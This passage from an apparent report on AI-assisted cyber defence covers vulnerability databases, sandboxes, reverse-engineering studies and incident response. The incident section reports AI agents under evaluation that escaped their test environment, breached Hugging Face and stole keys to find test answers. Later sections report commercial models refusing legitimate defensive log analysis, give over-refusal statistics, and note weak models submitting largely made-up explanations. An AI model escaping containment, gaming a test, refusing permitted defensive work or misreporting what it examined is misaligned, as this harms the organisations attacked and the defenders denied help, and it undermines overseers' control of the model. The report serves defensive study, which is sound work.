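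Because NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that already have a score, fewer disagreements between analysts will appear in the data. An administrator who sees one score may not realise that a second analyst would have chosen a different one.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Delays in database records matter more when attackers act quickly. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, studied 138 flaws that attackers exploited in 2023. Attackers had exploited 97 of them before a patch existed, and more than half of the other 41 within a month of the patch.

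Those figures are three years old, and the interval has probably shrunk now that models can use a patch to build exploits, as they did in ExploitBench.

Mandiant's figures also include only exploited flaws. Most CVEs are never exploited, so a flaw with an EPSS score of 2 percent can rank above four fifths of all flaws. A team therefore has to find the few urgent records quickly and can usually take longer over the rest.

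Bos found that NIST's median time to analyse a CVE fell from more than ten days in January 2026 to just under two in June. The June figure is too low because it excludes CVEs still awaiting analysis, which could only raise the median. Even two days is a long time when attackers are already using the flaw, so defenders should rely on the vendor's advisory and on CISA for the first few days.

Inaccurate timestamps in CVE records make it harder to measure the gap between a vulnerability's publication and its use in attacks. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Until then, anyone who calculates the gap from those records may get the wrong figure. Mandiant avoided this problem by measuring from the patch's release.

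No database could be fast enough for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit, or that become public, before a fix is available. Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed 1,411 flaws, three of them zero-days, according to a headline that O'Flaherty links to.

### Funding for the CVE program

MITRE runs the CVE program under a contract with CISA that nearly lapsed in April 2025. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that CISA used an option to extend it for 11 months, to March 2026. CISA says the problem was contract administration, not a lack of money.

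The scare led some of the program's board members to set up the CVE Foundation, which planned to run the program with CISA as one of several contributors. Luxembourg's incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme, and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered.

The CVE program is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 21 January record that funding would not lapse in March and that plans extended well beyond then. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that the program appeared to have gained a protected line in CISA's budget. It is hard for outsiders to judge how long this arrangement will last because the contract is secret. A board member has repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE has refused.

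Congress could make the program more stable by writing CISA's role into law through a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). On 30 June the House rejected the rule for debating that bill, so members never voted on the amendment (runZero, 2026). *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports officials' warnings that rigid rules could make the program less adaptable.

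NIST's analysts work for a different agency, so secure funding for CVE numbers does not pay for them. CISA published a plan in September to improve the records at their source, but Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of its proposed measures of success could already be calculated and "simply aren't shared publicly".

### Which tasks the records support

Vulnerability databases work best when an organisation uses widely distributed software and wants to know which published flaws affect it. If a flaw's record includes the product name, a scanner can find matches in minutes, and KEV and EPSS help prioritise the results. This doesn't require an AI model, though a restricted model with access to the records can explain them and draft a patching plan.

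The records don't cover undisclosed flaws. They also rarely cover in-house software, since there is no outside customer to warn and usually no CVE. An in-house payroll program with the same flaw as DocShare would pass every scan that relied on matching names. In these cases, a capable general model that can search the source code for flaws, such as Opus 5, is a much better tool than a database.

Vulnerability databases also don't cover misconfigurations. A CVE describes a flaw in a product, but an intruder may get in because an administrator left a default password in place or gave a service account too many rights. These mistakes differ between installations, so there is no common record to match. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks included weaknesses of this kind, which patching all the software would not have removed.

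It is also hard to tell from a record whether a flaw matters on a particular machine. DocShare's score of 9.8 assumes that an attacker can reach the server from the internet. If the company runs it on an isolated network or has switched off the feature that contains the flaw, the danger is far smaller. The CVE program is testing a way for suppliers to state whether a flaw in a component affects their own products. This would remove some false alarms but would not cover a customer's own settings. Someone still has to inspect the server and, if the answer remains unclear, try the attack. Testers often start from code in public exploit archives.

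## Sandboxes, decompilers and unfamiliar malware

Catalogues and databases help once someone has described an attack, but a malware analyst often starts with a file that nobody has described and has to run it or read its code to find out what it does. Good tools exist for both jobs, and they all work without a language model. However, they produce a lot of detail that someone has to interpret.

### From upload to report

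When an analyst uploads a file, a typical sandbox first calculates the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and checks whether anyone has submitted the same file before. It also runs signature scanners, which search the file for patterns from known malware. Then it opens the file in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. Monitoring software records the processes the program starts, the files it writes, the Registry settings it changes and the addresses it contacts. After a few minutes, the sandbox stops the program, resets the machine and turns the recording into a report, often with ATT&CK labels.

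Many signature scanners use YARA, a language for describing patterns of text or bytes. A YARA rule can identify a known malware family almost instantly, without running the file, but it fails if the malware's author has scrambled or rewritten the part the rule matches. Much malware also has no family name. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues) cites research in which malicious files with only a generic label outnumbered those from a well-defined family by 1.3 to 1. A scanner may therefore correctly flag a file as malicious but, in more than half of cases, give almost no information about what it is.

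### What a report leaves open

Researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike built a test of how well language models understand sandbox reports. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with a shortened, made-up report on a file called `invoice_scanner.exe`. The table shows what the report lists and the questions an analyst would still have.

| In the report | Still unclear |
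|---|---|
| `invoice_scanner.exe` started `rundll32.exe`, which started `svchost.exe` | Why an invoice program needs a process that normally hosts Windows services |
| Connections to 93.184.216.34 and 172.217.11.14 | Whether it sent data or fetched instructions |
| A new file, `report.docx`, in a public folder | Whether the document is a decoy or a collection of stolen text |
| A malicious library and an encoded PowerShell script | What the script does once decoded |
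| ATT&CK labels for changing the Registry and for injecting code into another process | Which Registry setting, and which process |

The analyst can safely call this file malicious, but deciding what the program is for is much harder. A password stealer and the first stage of a ransomware attack could both leave this record. Background knowledge helps the analyst interpret it. The second address is in a range that belongs to Google, so an experienced analyst might guess that the program was checking for an internet connection. A newcomer might list the address as the attacker's server, and a firewall rule based on that list would block Google.

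The sandbox report also covers only one run on one machine. If the program waits until it finds accounting software or a company network, a sandbox that has neither will not show what it does next.

Deleting `invoice_scanner.exe` is not enough to remove the program, because the library may still be on the disk and the changed Registry setting may load it the next time the computer starts. A full sandbox report would normally list both the library and the setting. But it would not include anything else the program downloaded on the victim's machine after the intruder sent a command, so the responder would have to search that machine for it.

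### The first two minutes

Security companies receive so many files that they cannot run each one for long. In *Does Every Second Count?* (2021), Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues measured how long sandboxes run a file by submitting a harmless program that contacted their own server at regular intervals. Within a month, 32 sandboxes had run it. Twenty-three ran it once, for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and five ran it several times for 2 to 3 minutes. The other four shortened the program's pauses, so all its messages arrived in a burst.

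To find out what such short runs miss, Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 malware samples in an emulator that logged which pieces of code ran and when. Most samples either stopped within two minutes or were still running after ten. Of all the code that ran, 98 percent had run within the first two minutes. A malware detector trained on the logs also did best with data from those two minutes.

However, the samples typically executed only 10 to 40 percent of their code, and running them longer would have added little. Some of the rest is probably unused standard library code, but some may be functions that an intruder can switch on later. An analyst cannot tell which from the sandbox report and has to read the code.

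Network addresses take longer to appear. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Rossow and others that ran samples for up to an hour. The first five minutes revealed 95 percent of the network protocols but only 23.6 percent of the addresses and other endpoints that the samples contacted. An analyst who wants a list of addresses to block should therefore let the sample run much longer than one who only wants to know what kind of program it is.

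Malware authors sometimes try to outlast a sandbox by making their programs pause. Küchler and colleagues found that such pauses made a marked difference for only about 3 percent of samples. That figure excludes programs that check for signs of an artificial machine, such as the absence of a human user, and do nothing suspicious if they find them. An uneventful report is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, because the file may have detected the sandbox.

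### The same file on different machines

Malware also behaves differently from one real computer to the next. Avllazagaj and colleagues studied records that an antivirus company collected in 2018 from 5.4 million Windows machines in 113 countries. The records covered 7.6 million runs of about 26,000 programs, of which 2,424 later turned out to be malware.

The number of actions a program took, such as creating a file or changing a Registry setting, varied six times as much between machines for malware as for harmless programs. The number of newly created files varied 15 times as much. Harmless programs tended to use the same file names when they ran again on the same machine weeks later, whereas malware used almost entirely different ones. A responder who searched a company's computers for the exact file names in one sandbox report could easily miss infected machines.

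The worm Ramnit, for example, uses an exploit to gain more control when it runs without administrator rights on a vulnerable copy of Windows 7. The exploit creates many mutexes, which are markers that programs use to avoid interfering with each other. Ramnit skips the exploit if it already has administrator rights or is running on another version of Windows. An analyst who had only seen it in a Windows 7 sandbox might take the mutexes as a reliable sign of Ramnit and write a detection rule that failed on most real machines. Windows 7 was a popular choice for sandboxes, and the CyberSOCEval reports also came from Windows 7 machines.

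Differences like these can also lead a sandbox to name the wrong malware family. When Avllazagaj and colleagues grouped recordings by similarity, a third of the malware samples ended up in more than one group. If the sandbox bases the name on a single run, a responder might follow removal instructions for different malware.

On average, file names from three machines were enough to cover 90 percent of a sample's runs, and using more than four machines added little. A company could therefore run a suspicious file on three or four virtual machines with different settings, including one that resembles its own office computers. This takes some computing time but no knowledge of how to carry out attacks.

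Avllazagaj and colleagues left out runs that the antivirus software had interrupted, so their data may be missing the malware that was easiest to recognise.

### Reading the code

To understand the code that never ran, an analyst has to reverse engineer it. A compiled program consists of numbers that the processor treats as instructions. A disassembler translates these numbers into readable instructions one at a time. A decompiler reconstructs something like the original source code. IDA, a commercial program, and Ghidra, a free one from the US National Security Agency, do both.

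Some information is lost for good. Shang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, give the example of a function that encrypts or decrypts data with AES, a standard cipher. In the source code it is called `AES_cbc_encrypt`, and a comment explains how it works. Before releasing a program, developers often strip out such names. After decompilation, the function comes down to this:

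`if a6 is set, call sub_1B6E10 with sub_0BA6E0; otherwise call sub_1B6F50 with sub_0BAAA0`

The names beginning with `sub_` only give locations in the program. Anyone who can read code will see that the function passes its inputs to one of two other functions, depending on the last input. To learn that it involves encryption, they have to open those two functions and recognise the cipher.

Even then, they would not know what the program is for, because a backup tool and a piece of ransomware could contain the same function. The two differ in which files they encrypt, whether they delete the originals and who ends up with the key. An analyst has to work out each of these from other parts of the program.

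Malware authors often use obfuscation to make their programs harder to analyze. They may add pointless instructions, rearrange the order in which code runs or keep most of the program encrypted until it starts. Even ordinary programs take a long time to read. *OGhidra*, a project that connects language models to Ghidra, estimates that an analyst can spend weeks on one moderately complex program. If a model could cut that to an hour, a team without such a model would be at a serious disadvantage.

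### Analysts with and without a model

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested how much a model helps people reverse engineer software. They gave two programs to each of 24 novices, who had two years' experience on average, and 24 experts, who had six. One program was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other was a file manager that encrypted its users' files. Each program contained a secret file, and participants had to explain how someone could read it.

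All participants worked in IDA and could not run the programs. For one of the two programs, chosen at random, they also had a language model built into IDA. They picked the model from a list of five, with GPT-4o as the default for anyone unsure. It could summarise a function, suggest names, identify well-known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. Two researchers marked every explanation out of eight, and Basque and colleagues calculated an understanding rate by dividing the marks by the time taken.

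With the model, the novices' rate roughly doubled and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which hardly changed.

The experts' results on individual functions suggest why. With the model, they were more than twice as fast on four functions that contained standard algorithms, such as Base64, a common way of writing data as text. But they took more than three times as long on two functions the researchers had designed themselves. The model may have freed experts to study the unusual code more carefully, or given them misleading answers they had to check.

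AI models generally did better with familiar code. Basque and colleagues compared the names that people and models gave to functions with what each function did. On 13 functions with known algorithms, the models were right 85 percent of the time and people 66 percent. On 37 other functions, the models were right 57 percent of the time and people 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

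People who named many functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names supplied by the model made no measurable difference. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to decide what the code is for, a step the analyst can skip by accepting the model's name.

About a fifth of the written explanations contained a mistake. People with and without the model made mistakes equally often, but some of those made with the model were more serious. Three participants, all with the model, described a flaw that did not exist. The model had suggested to each of them a buffer overflow in a different function of the server program, and each spent more than three times as long as average on that function. During an incident, investigating a nonexistent flaw could give the real intruder more time to act.

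Participants who often asked the model to look for vulnerabilities understood the programs less well. The model may have caused this, but people who were already stuck may have asked more often.

These results come from sessions in 2024 and 2025 that used models much weaker than today's and programs that were neither malware nor obfuscated. The results are better evidence about how people use a model's answers than about how good those answers are now.

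### Models working alone

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine newer models and let them operate IDA themselves. Each model had five attempts at each program. Another model, GPT-5.1, marked the explanations out of seven, and its decisions matched those of human markers in 94.5 percent of a sample of 200. The table compares average scores for some of the models with those of the earlier participants, whom the researchers ranked by understanding rate.

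| | Server program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three best models were about as good as the ten best people. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on the server program and 47 on the file manager.

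Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8's training, but the model still understood two unfamiliar compiled programs as well as skilled reverse engineers did. This is good evidence that an analyst does not need a model trained on cyber tasks, at least for reading small programs without obfuscation. The result may not hold for a filtered model, since Opus 4.8 had almost certainly read a lot about reverse engineering in pretraining. The programs' source code was also public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out that a model had seen it.

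Kimi K3 is open-weight, so a security team could in principle run it on its own machines and keep confidential files in-house. But it needs specialised data-centre hardware, and the models that fit on a single graphics card did much worse.

Some of the weaker models failed in a way that could mislead an analyst who had not read the code. In 17 runs a model scored zero, and in about 70 percent of those it used the tools at most twice before submitting a full explanation that it had largely made up. Checking how many functions the model opened would quickly catch the worst cases.

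These models did poorly partly because they used the tools badly. When Doria and colleagues pasted the whole decompiled server program into the prompt, Gemma 4's average rose from 3.2 to 6.8, about as high as the best people scored. A team with modest hardware might therefore get much more out of a small model by giving it all the code at once.

This only works if the code fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 ordinary programs to see how many would fit. A window of a million tokens was too small for 1.9 percent of Linux system programs and 39.1 percent of Windows applications. Disassembled code took up about twice as much space as decompiled code.

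Large programs could also be a problem for the best models. The human participants kept going back to functions they had already seen, while these models jumped around the program, read nearly all of it once and relied on having everything in the context window. If a program were too large for that, they would have to choose what to read and remember what they had found, and this experiment did not test how well they can do either.

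### Questions about sandbox reports

On malware, CyberSOCEval comes closer to an analyst's work. Deason and colleagues ran real malware, including ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable security software, in CrowdStrike's sandbox. They used a language model to write 609 questions about the sandbox's reports, and security experts checked each question. A question could have up to ten correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others.

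The models, from 2025 or earlier, got between 23 and 34 percent of the questions entirely right, compared with 0.63 percent for random guessing. This scoring understates the models' ability because it gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a model judged each option correctly 86 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get a seven-option question entirely right only about a third of the time. An analyst still needs a complete answer, because if a model finds only four of the five changes a piece of malware made, the fifth would stay in place.

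Models trained to reason at length before answering benefited less from it here than they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that nobody had trained them to reason about security data. If so, general reasoning ability was not enough for this job in 2025. Those models are now more than a year old, and Opus 5's progress on other security tasks without cyber training suggests that newer models would do better.

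The questions may also test knowledge as much as the ability to read a report. One sample question for `invoice_scanner.exe` is which Windows function most strongly suggests that a program is injecting code into another process. Someone with a security background could answer it without opening the report. If many of the real questions are like this, it would help explain why the models did about as well with shortened reports as with full ones. A filtered model could then lose marks because it lacked knowledge of the technique, even if it had interpreted every line of the log correctly.

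Full sandbox reports are often too long for small models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives no results on CyberSOCEval's malware questions, because its models were trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens. A complete CyberSOCEval prompt can reach 128,000 tokens, and even a shortened one has about 32,000. A team that plans to use a small security model on sandbox reports should first check that the model can handle reports of that length.

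### Explaining the code and missing the purpose

Suppose a decompiled function reads the computer's language settings and ends the program if it finds Russian. Any good coding model could explain what the function does, but it might conclude that the program probably doesn't support Russian yet and miss the most useful clue. An experienced analyst would think of ransomware, because some Russian-speaking gangs write their malware to spare computers in their own region.

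It is unclear how often this would happen with a filtered model. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4CodeRE*, argue that most models for decompiling code were trained on ordinary programs and not adapted to malicious ones. They use this to justify building their own model, so they have a reason to stress the weakness. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, reviewed 48 published papers and found that models invent things, produce results that are hard to reproduce and are poor at working out what instructions do inside the machine. These problems are more general, and more knowledge of malware would not necessarily fix any of them.

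The naming results from Basque and colleagues suggest how a filtered model might perform. Their models did well on algorithms with plenty of public documentation and less well on code invented for the test. A common way of hiding stolen data is a known algorithm to a model trained on text about malware. A filtered model would have to treat the same code as new, so its accuracy might fall towards the level Basque's models reached on invented code.

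Strong coding models may still need less help than this suggests. When Doria and colleagues gave models the original source code, with all the names missing from the decompiled code, the leading commercial models as a group did not improve significantly. They could apparently infer most of the information in the names without seeing them. But both programs were small and complete, whereas with malware, part of the evidence is often on a server that the analyst cannot reach.

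*Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), a talk at the reverse-engineering conference Recon, gives some support to the idea that deobfuscation is mostly a programming puzzle. It argues that models still do not understand obfuscated code perfectly but can now run the specialised tools that deobfuscate it. A filtered model that writes good code should be able to learn these tools from their manuals, unless the filter removed the manuals. The forum proposal described earlier, for example, would have removed material about IDA.

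None of these experiments compares a model that has read about malware with an equally capable one that has not. The experiments by Basque, Doria and their colleagues used harmless programs. CyberSOCEval used real malware, but its questions were about the malware's behaviour, not its code. Doria and colleagues also mention BinREX, an automated agent that its developers have tried on malware in industry. Success there would show that an agent can do the work, but not how much of the success came from having read about malware.

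A fairly simple, direct test would be to give both models the same decompiled malware and separately mark their answers on what the code does and what the attacker wanted it for. If the filtered model fell behind only on the attacker's purpose, an analyst could make up much of the difference with reference material. For instance, ATT&CK has an entry on malware that checks a computer's language. The analyst could search for that behaviour and paste the entry into the prompt.

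A filtered model's disadvantage should be greatest on malware that has already been described, such as last year's, and smaller on malware that uses a new trick, because an unfiltered model wouldn't have read about that trick either.

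## Incident response when the model will not help

Losing a model's help can do more harm in incident response than in malware analysis, because a responder may have to work while the intruder is still inside the network, while an analyst can often take a few days over a difficult file. In July 2026, commercial models refused much of the work partway through Hugging Face's investigation of a breach.

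### Four and a half days in July

The intruder was a group of AI agents. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of cyber skills, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the wider internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. They then searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. Fortune (2026) described this as apparently one of the first real examples of AI carrying out such an attack by itself.

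According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software to run their commands on a company machine. From there they collected keys to the company's cloud systems and moved into several groups of internal servers.

The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an outside summary of Hugging Face's later technical report.

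| Day | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up remote control |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking around |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through the servers and the network |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code systems |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access and cleaning up |

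About two thirds of the actions took place at the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the old alerts were slower.

Most of the actions failed, but the failures also left records for someone to interpret.

### Reading 17,000 log entries

A language model helped discover the breach at Hugging Face, which uses one to sort through its security logs. Several signals together pointed to an intrusion. The responders then ran agents over the full attack log to rebuild the timeline, extract indicators of compromise, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

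They started with commercial models, through the providers' APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers the agents had used for remote control, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work", so the models may have done some of it.

The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. According to Hugging Face, the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

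The claim about speed is plausible. If one person spent a minute on each of the roughly 17,600 actions, the job would take about 290 hours. The technical report sorts the actions into 6,280 groups, and a minute on each group would still take about 105 hours. Ten people could finish that in less than two working days, but only if someone had already sorted the log.

However, the disclosure does not include an error rate for GLM 5.2, and a timeline produced quickly is less useful if it leaves out a stolen key.

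### Did the refusals delay the response?

Bianco writes that switching to GLM 5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. The company mentions no delay in its disclosure, though trying one set of models and then setting up another must have taken some time. Writing for SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's response team reviewed, also describes a switch during the incident. None of the three says how long the switch took.

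A delay at this stage probably made little difference to how far the intruder got, because the agents had probably done most of their work before anyone could ask a model about the log. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the agents' last recorded actions were on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face lost more time before it detected the intrusion. One reason, according to Lee, is that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to escalate.

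Slow analysis can still do harm after an attack has ended. Until responders know which credentials an intruder took, they cannot be sure the intruder is locked out or tell customers whether their data is safe. Hugging Face was still investigating whether customer data was safe when it published its disclosure.

But the company could take some of the most important steps without waiting for the analysis. It revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. According to Lee, it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover test code looked exactly like real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee thinks rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that the attacker may have partly invented. Rebuilding is expensive and disruptive, but a team can do it without asking a model about attacks.

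### What records and simple tools could have done

Public records would have given Hugging Face only limited help. ATT&CK has entries for stealing credentials and moving between machines, so the team could have used it to organise its findings. A vulnerability database would have been little use for the break-in itself, because the weaknesses were in Hugging Face's own data processing. It also would not have listed the flaw in Artifactory, which was unknown when the agents used it.

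Indicator feeds would probably have failed too, because the agents worked from many short-lived environments and kept switching the public services they used for remote control. A vendor would have had little time to list an address before the agents abandoned it, and a company that blocked a whole public service might have stopped its own staff from using it.

Ordinary scripts could have done more, since they can sort a log by time, extract every address and search for the names of the company's own keys. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the technical report, noticed that the agents had added `DryRun=True` to every destructive command they sent to the cloud systems. This setting simulates an action without carrying it out. Once someone has noticed the pattern, a single search can filter out all those commands.

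But the responders could not have used a script to determine whether a strange file was a rootkit or test code. The log also contained the agents' written reasoning, and anyone reading it would have had to work out which parts were true.

Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems throughout a network before an attack. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake password, so an alert from one needs very little interpretation. This is particularly useful to a team with a restricted model, because it leaves fewer ambiguous events to ask the model about.

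### Arranging help beforehand

Hugging Face is an obvious target and could perhaps have avoided the problem by applying in advance for vetted access, for example through OpenAI's scheme.

But approval from OpenAI would not have changed how Anthropic's models responded. A team that relies on vetted access has to enrol with every provider it might use. The log would still have gone to an outside company, along with any working credentials in it.

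Lee doubts that special permission is enough: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face similarly recommends having a capable model ready on one's own machines, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

That is easier for Hugging Face than for most companies. In the comments on its disclosure, one person asked whether the much smaller Qwen 3.6 27B would be good enough for a company without large servers. Another replied that GLM 5.2 would run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Neither offered test results.

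A company could run its own test by giving a model the log from an old incident or a training exercise. Staff already know what happened, so they can see both what the model refuses and what it gets wrong. Bianco also recommends tracking how often models refuse during normal work, which would warn a team before an emergency.

Many refusals happen outside emergencies. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests. In one case, Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker. Such refusals are frustrating, but a team checking its code can usually wait a day or use a different tool.

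### Refusals in a student competition

Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse defenders, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the refusal rates are mainly of historical interest.

The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The rates varied much more by task:

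| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a machine harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These figures overstate outright refusals because Campbell and colleagues also counted answers that sent the student to a professional or gave only general advice. They sorted the answers and tasks by searching for keywords, which probably put some in the wrong category.

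The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned a defensive role or the competition, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers often make the same claim, so the models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign. A model cannot check the claim from the text alone, but vetted access avoids this problem.

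The models also refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" more often, 30.5 percent of the time against 11.2 percent for requests without them. But these words explained only part of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only sensitive words and claims of authority scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were apparently reacting to a request's overall resemblance to something harmful.

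### Why Hugging Face was blocked on log analysis

Hugging Face was also analysing logs, the one task in the table with no refusals, but its requests were refused, probably because they included large amounts of the attack itself. Campbell and colleagues explain that the students' questions about logs had little wording in common with attacks. A student might ask how to list failed logins, for example.

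The safeguards had also changed. The 2024 models were trained to refuse, and Fable 5 adds a classifier with a wide safety margin, which could block a log full of working exploit code because the log does not look clearly safe. Fable 5 can fall back to an older model, but that would not have helped Hugging Face if the older model also refused, and the company had trouble with both Fable and Opus.

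The size of the job made a block more likely too. Suppose a team splits a log into 200 parts, and a classifier wrongly blocks one part in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole log gets through is about 13 percent. A safeguard that rarely blocks someone asking single questions can interrupt most large investigations.

### What analysts ask on an ordinary day

Most security work involves much smaller questions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches for attacks and investigates alerts. The table lists the share of queries of each type and the sources most likely to answer them.

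| Type of request | Share of queries | What else could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or writing commands | 31% | The command's manual, with ATT&CK for why attackers use it |
| Writing and editing text | 22% | Any general model that accepts the text |
| Code, scripts and search patterns | 11% | A coding model, or a sandbox if the script will run |
| Everything else, including software, threats, malware and network traffic | 36% | Manuals, ATT&CK, threat reports or a sandbox, depending on the question |

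Suppose an analyst finds this command in an alert:

`schtasks /create /tn Updater /tr C:\Users\Public\u.exe /sc minute /mo 10`

Microsoft's manual explains every part of the command. The command creates a scheduled task called Updater, which runs the file `u.exe` every ten minutes. ATT&CK adds that intruders use scheduled tasks to keep a program running. A model without offensive knowledge could explain the command at once if its training data still included Windows manuals. None of these sources can show whether the company's own IT department created the task.

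The analysts seem to have used GPT-4 mainly for this sort of help. Singh and colleagues found that the analysts asked it to explain evidence and give context, and made the important decisions themselves.

The exchanges were also short. Analysts sent 532 series of related queries, and 57 percent of these contained only two queries. In half of those pairs, the second query came within two minutes of the first. By early 2024, the group was sending a little over 30 queries a day. If looking up each answer elsewhere took an extra five minutes, the group would lose about two and a half hours a day, or about six minutes for each of the 25 analysts who used the model in February.

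Public records and ordinary tools are usually fast enough for everyday questions, but not when there are thousands of commands to explain, as there were at Hugging Face.

The study probably makes substitutes look a little better than they are. The analysts were volunteers at one company, and one person sent about a sixth of the queries. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules prohibited analysts from pasting in confidential data, so they had to ask small questions that needed little context. Those are the easiest kind to look up. Analysts can hand a whole investigation to a current agent, so they lose more when it stops. There is little other research to compare this with. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 892 forum posts and notes how little anyone knows about real use.

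Refusals seem to have been a minor problem for eSentire's analysts. Singh and colleagues removed 32 of the original 3,122 queries because GPT-4 could not give a meaningful response, for instance when the analyst had forgotten to include the command. They did not count refusals separately, so some may remain among the other queries.

### Collecting the answer from several places

Finding the facts can take a while, even when they are all available. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe a project in which researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university's security centre. The researchers saw analysts handle many similar alerts while switching manually between poorly integrated tools, each of which supplied part of the answer.

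To investigate the `schtasks` command, an analyst might need one system to see who ran it, another to check the file's hash and a third to find out whether the same task exists elsewhere. A model connected to all three could collect the results in seconds. This mostly involves writing queries and reading the output, so a filtered model should do it nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Connecting a filtered model to existing tools may save more time than giving analysts another database to search.

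The last step in incident response is writing up the incident for a reader who might be a manager, an auditor or a lawyer. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested language models on this step with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents at Google. A filtered model could turn accurate notes into a clear summary without knowing much about attacks. A model with strict safeguards might be less help, because an honest summary has to describe what the attacker did.

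### More incidents at once

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a series of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are busy fixing flaws. But a responder handling several incidents has less time to look things up, and small delays add up across them.

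Some incidents need little investigation before the first response. Poireault (2026) reports in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* that an October attack on the OpenCode Console may have exposed customers' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A customer can replace an exposed key straight away, without a model or any knowledge of how the intruder got in. However, any of the customer's security agents that use the key will stop working until someone gives them the new one, whereas a model on the customer's own machines would keep running.

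### A wrong answer instead of a refusal

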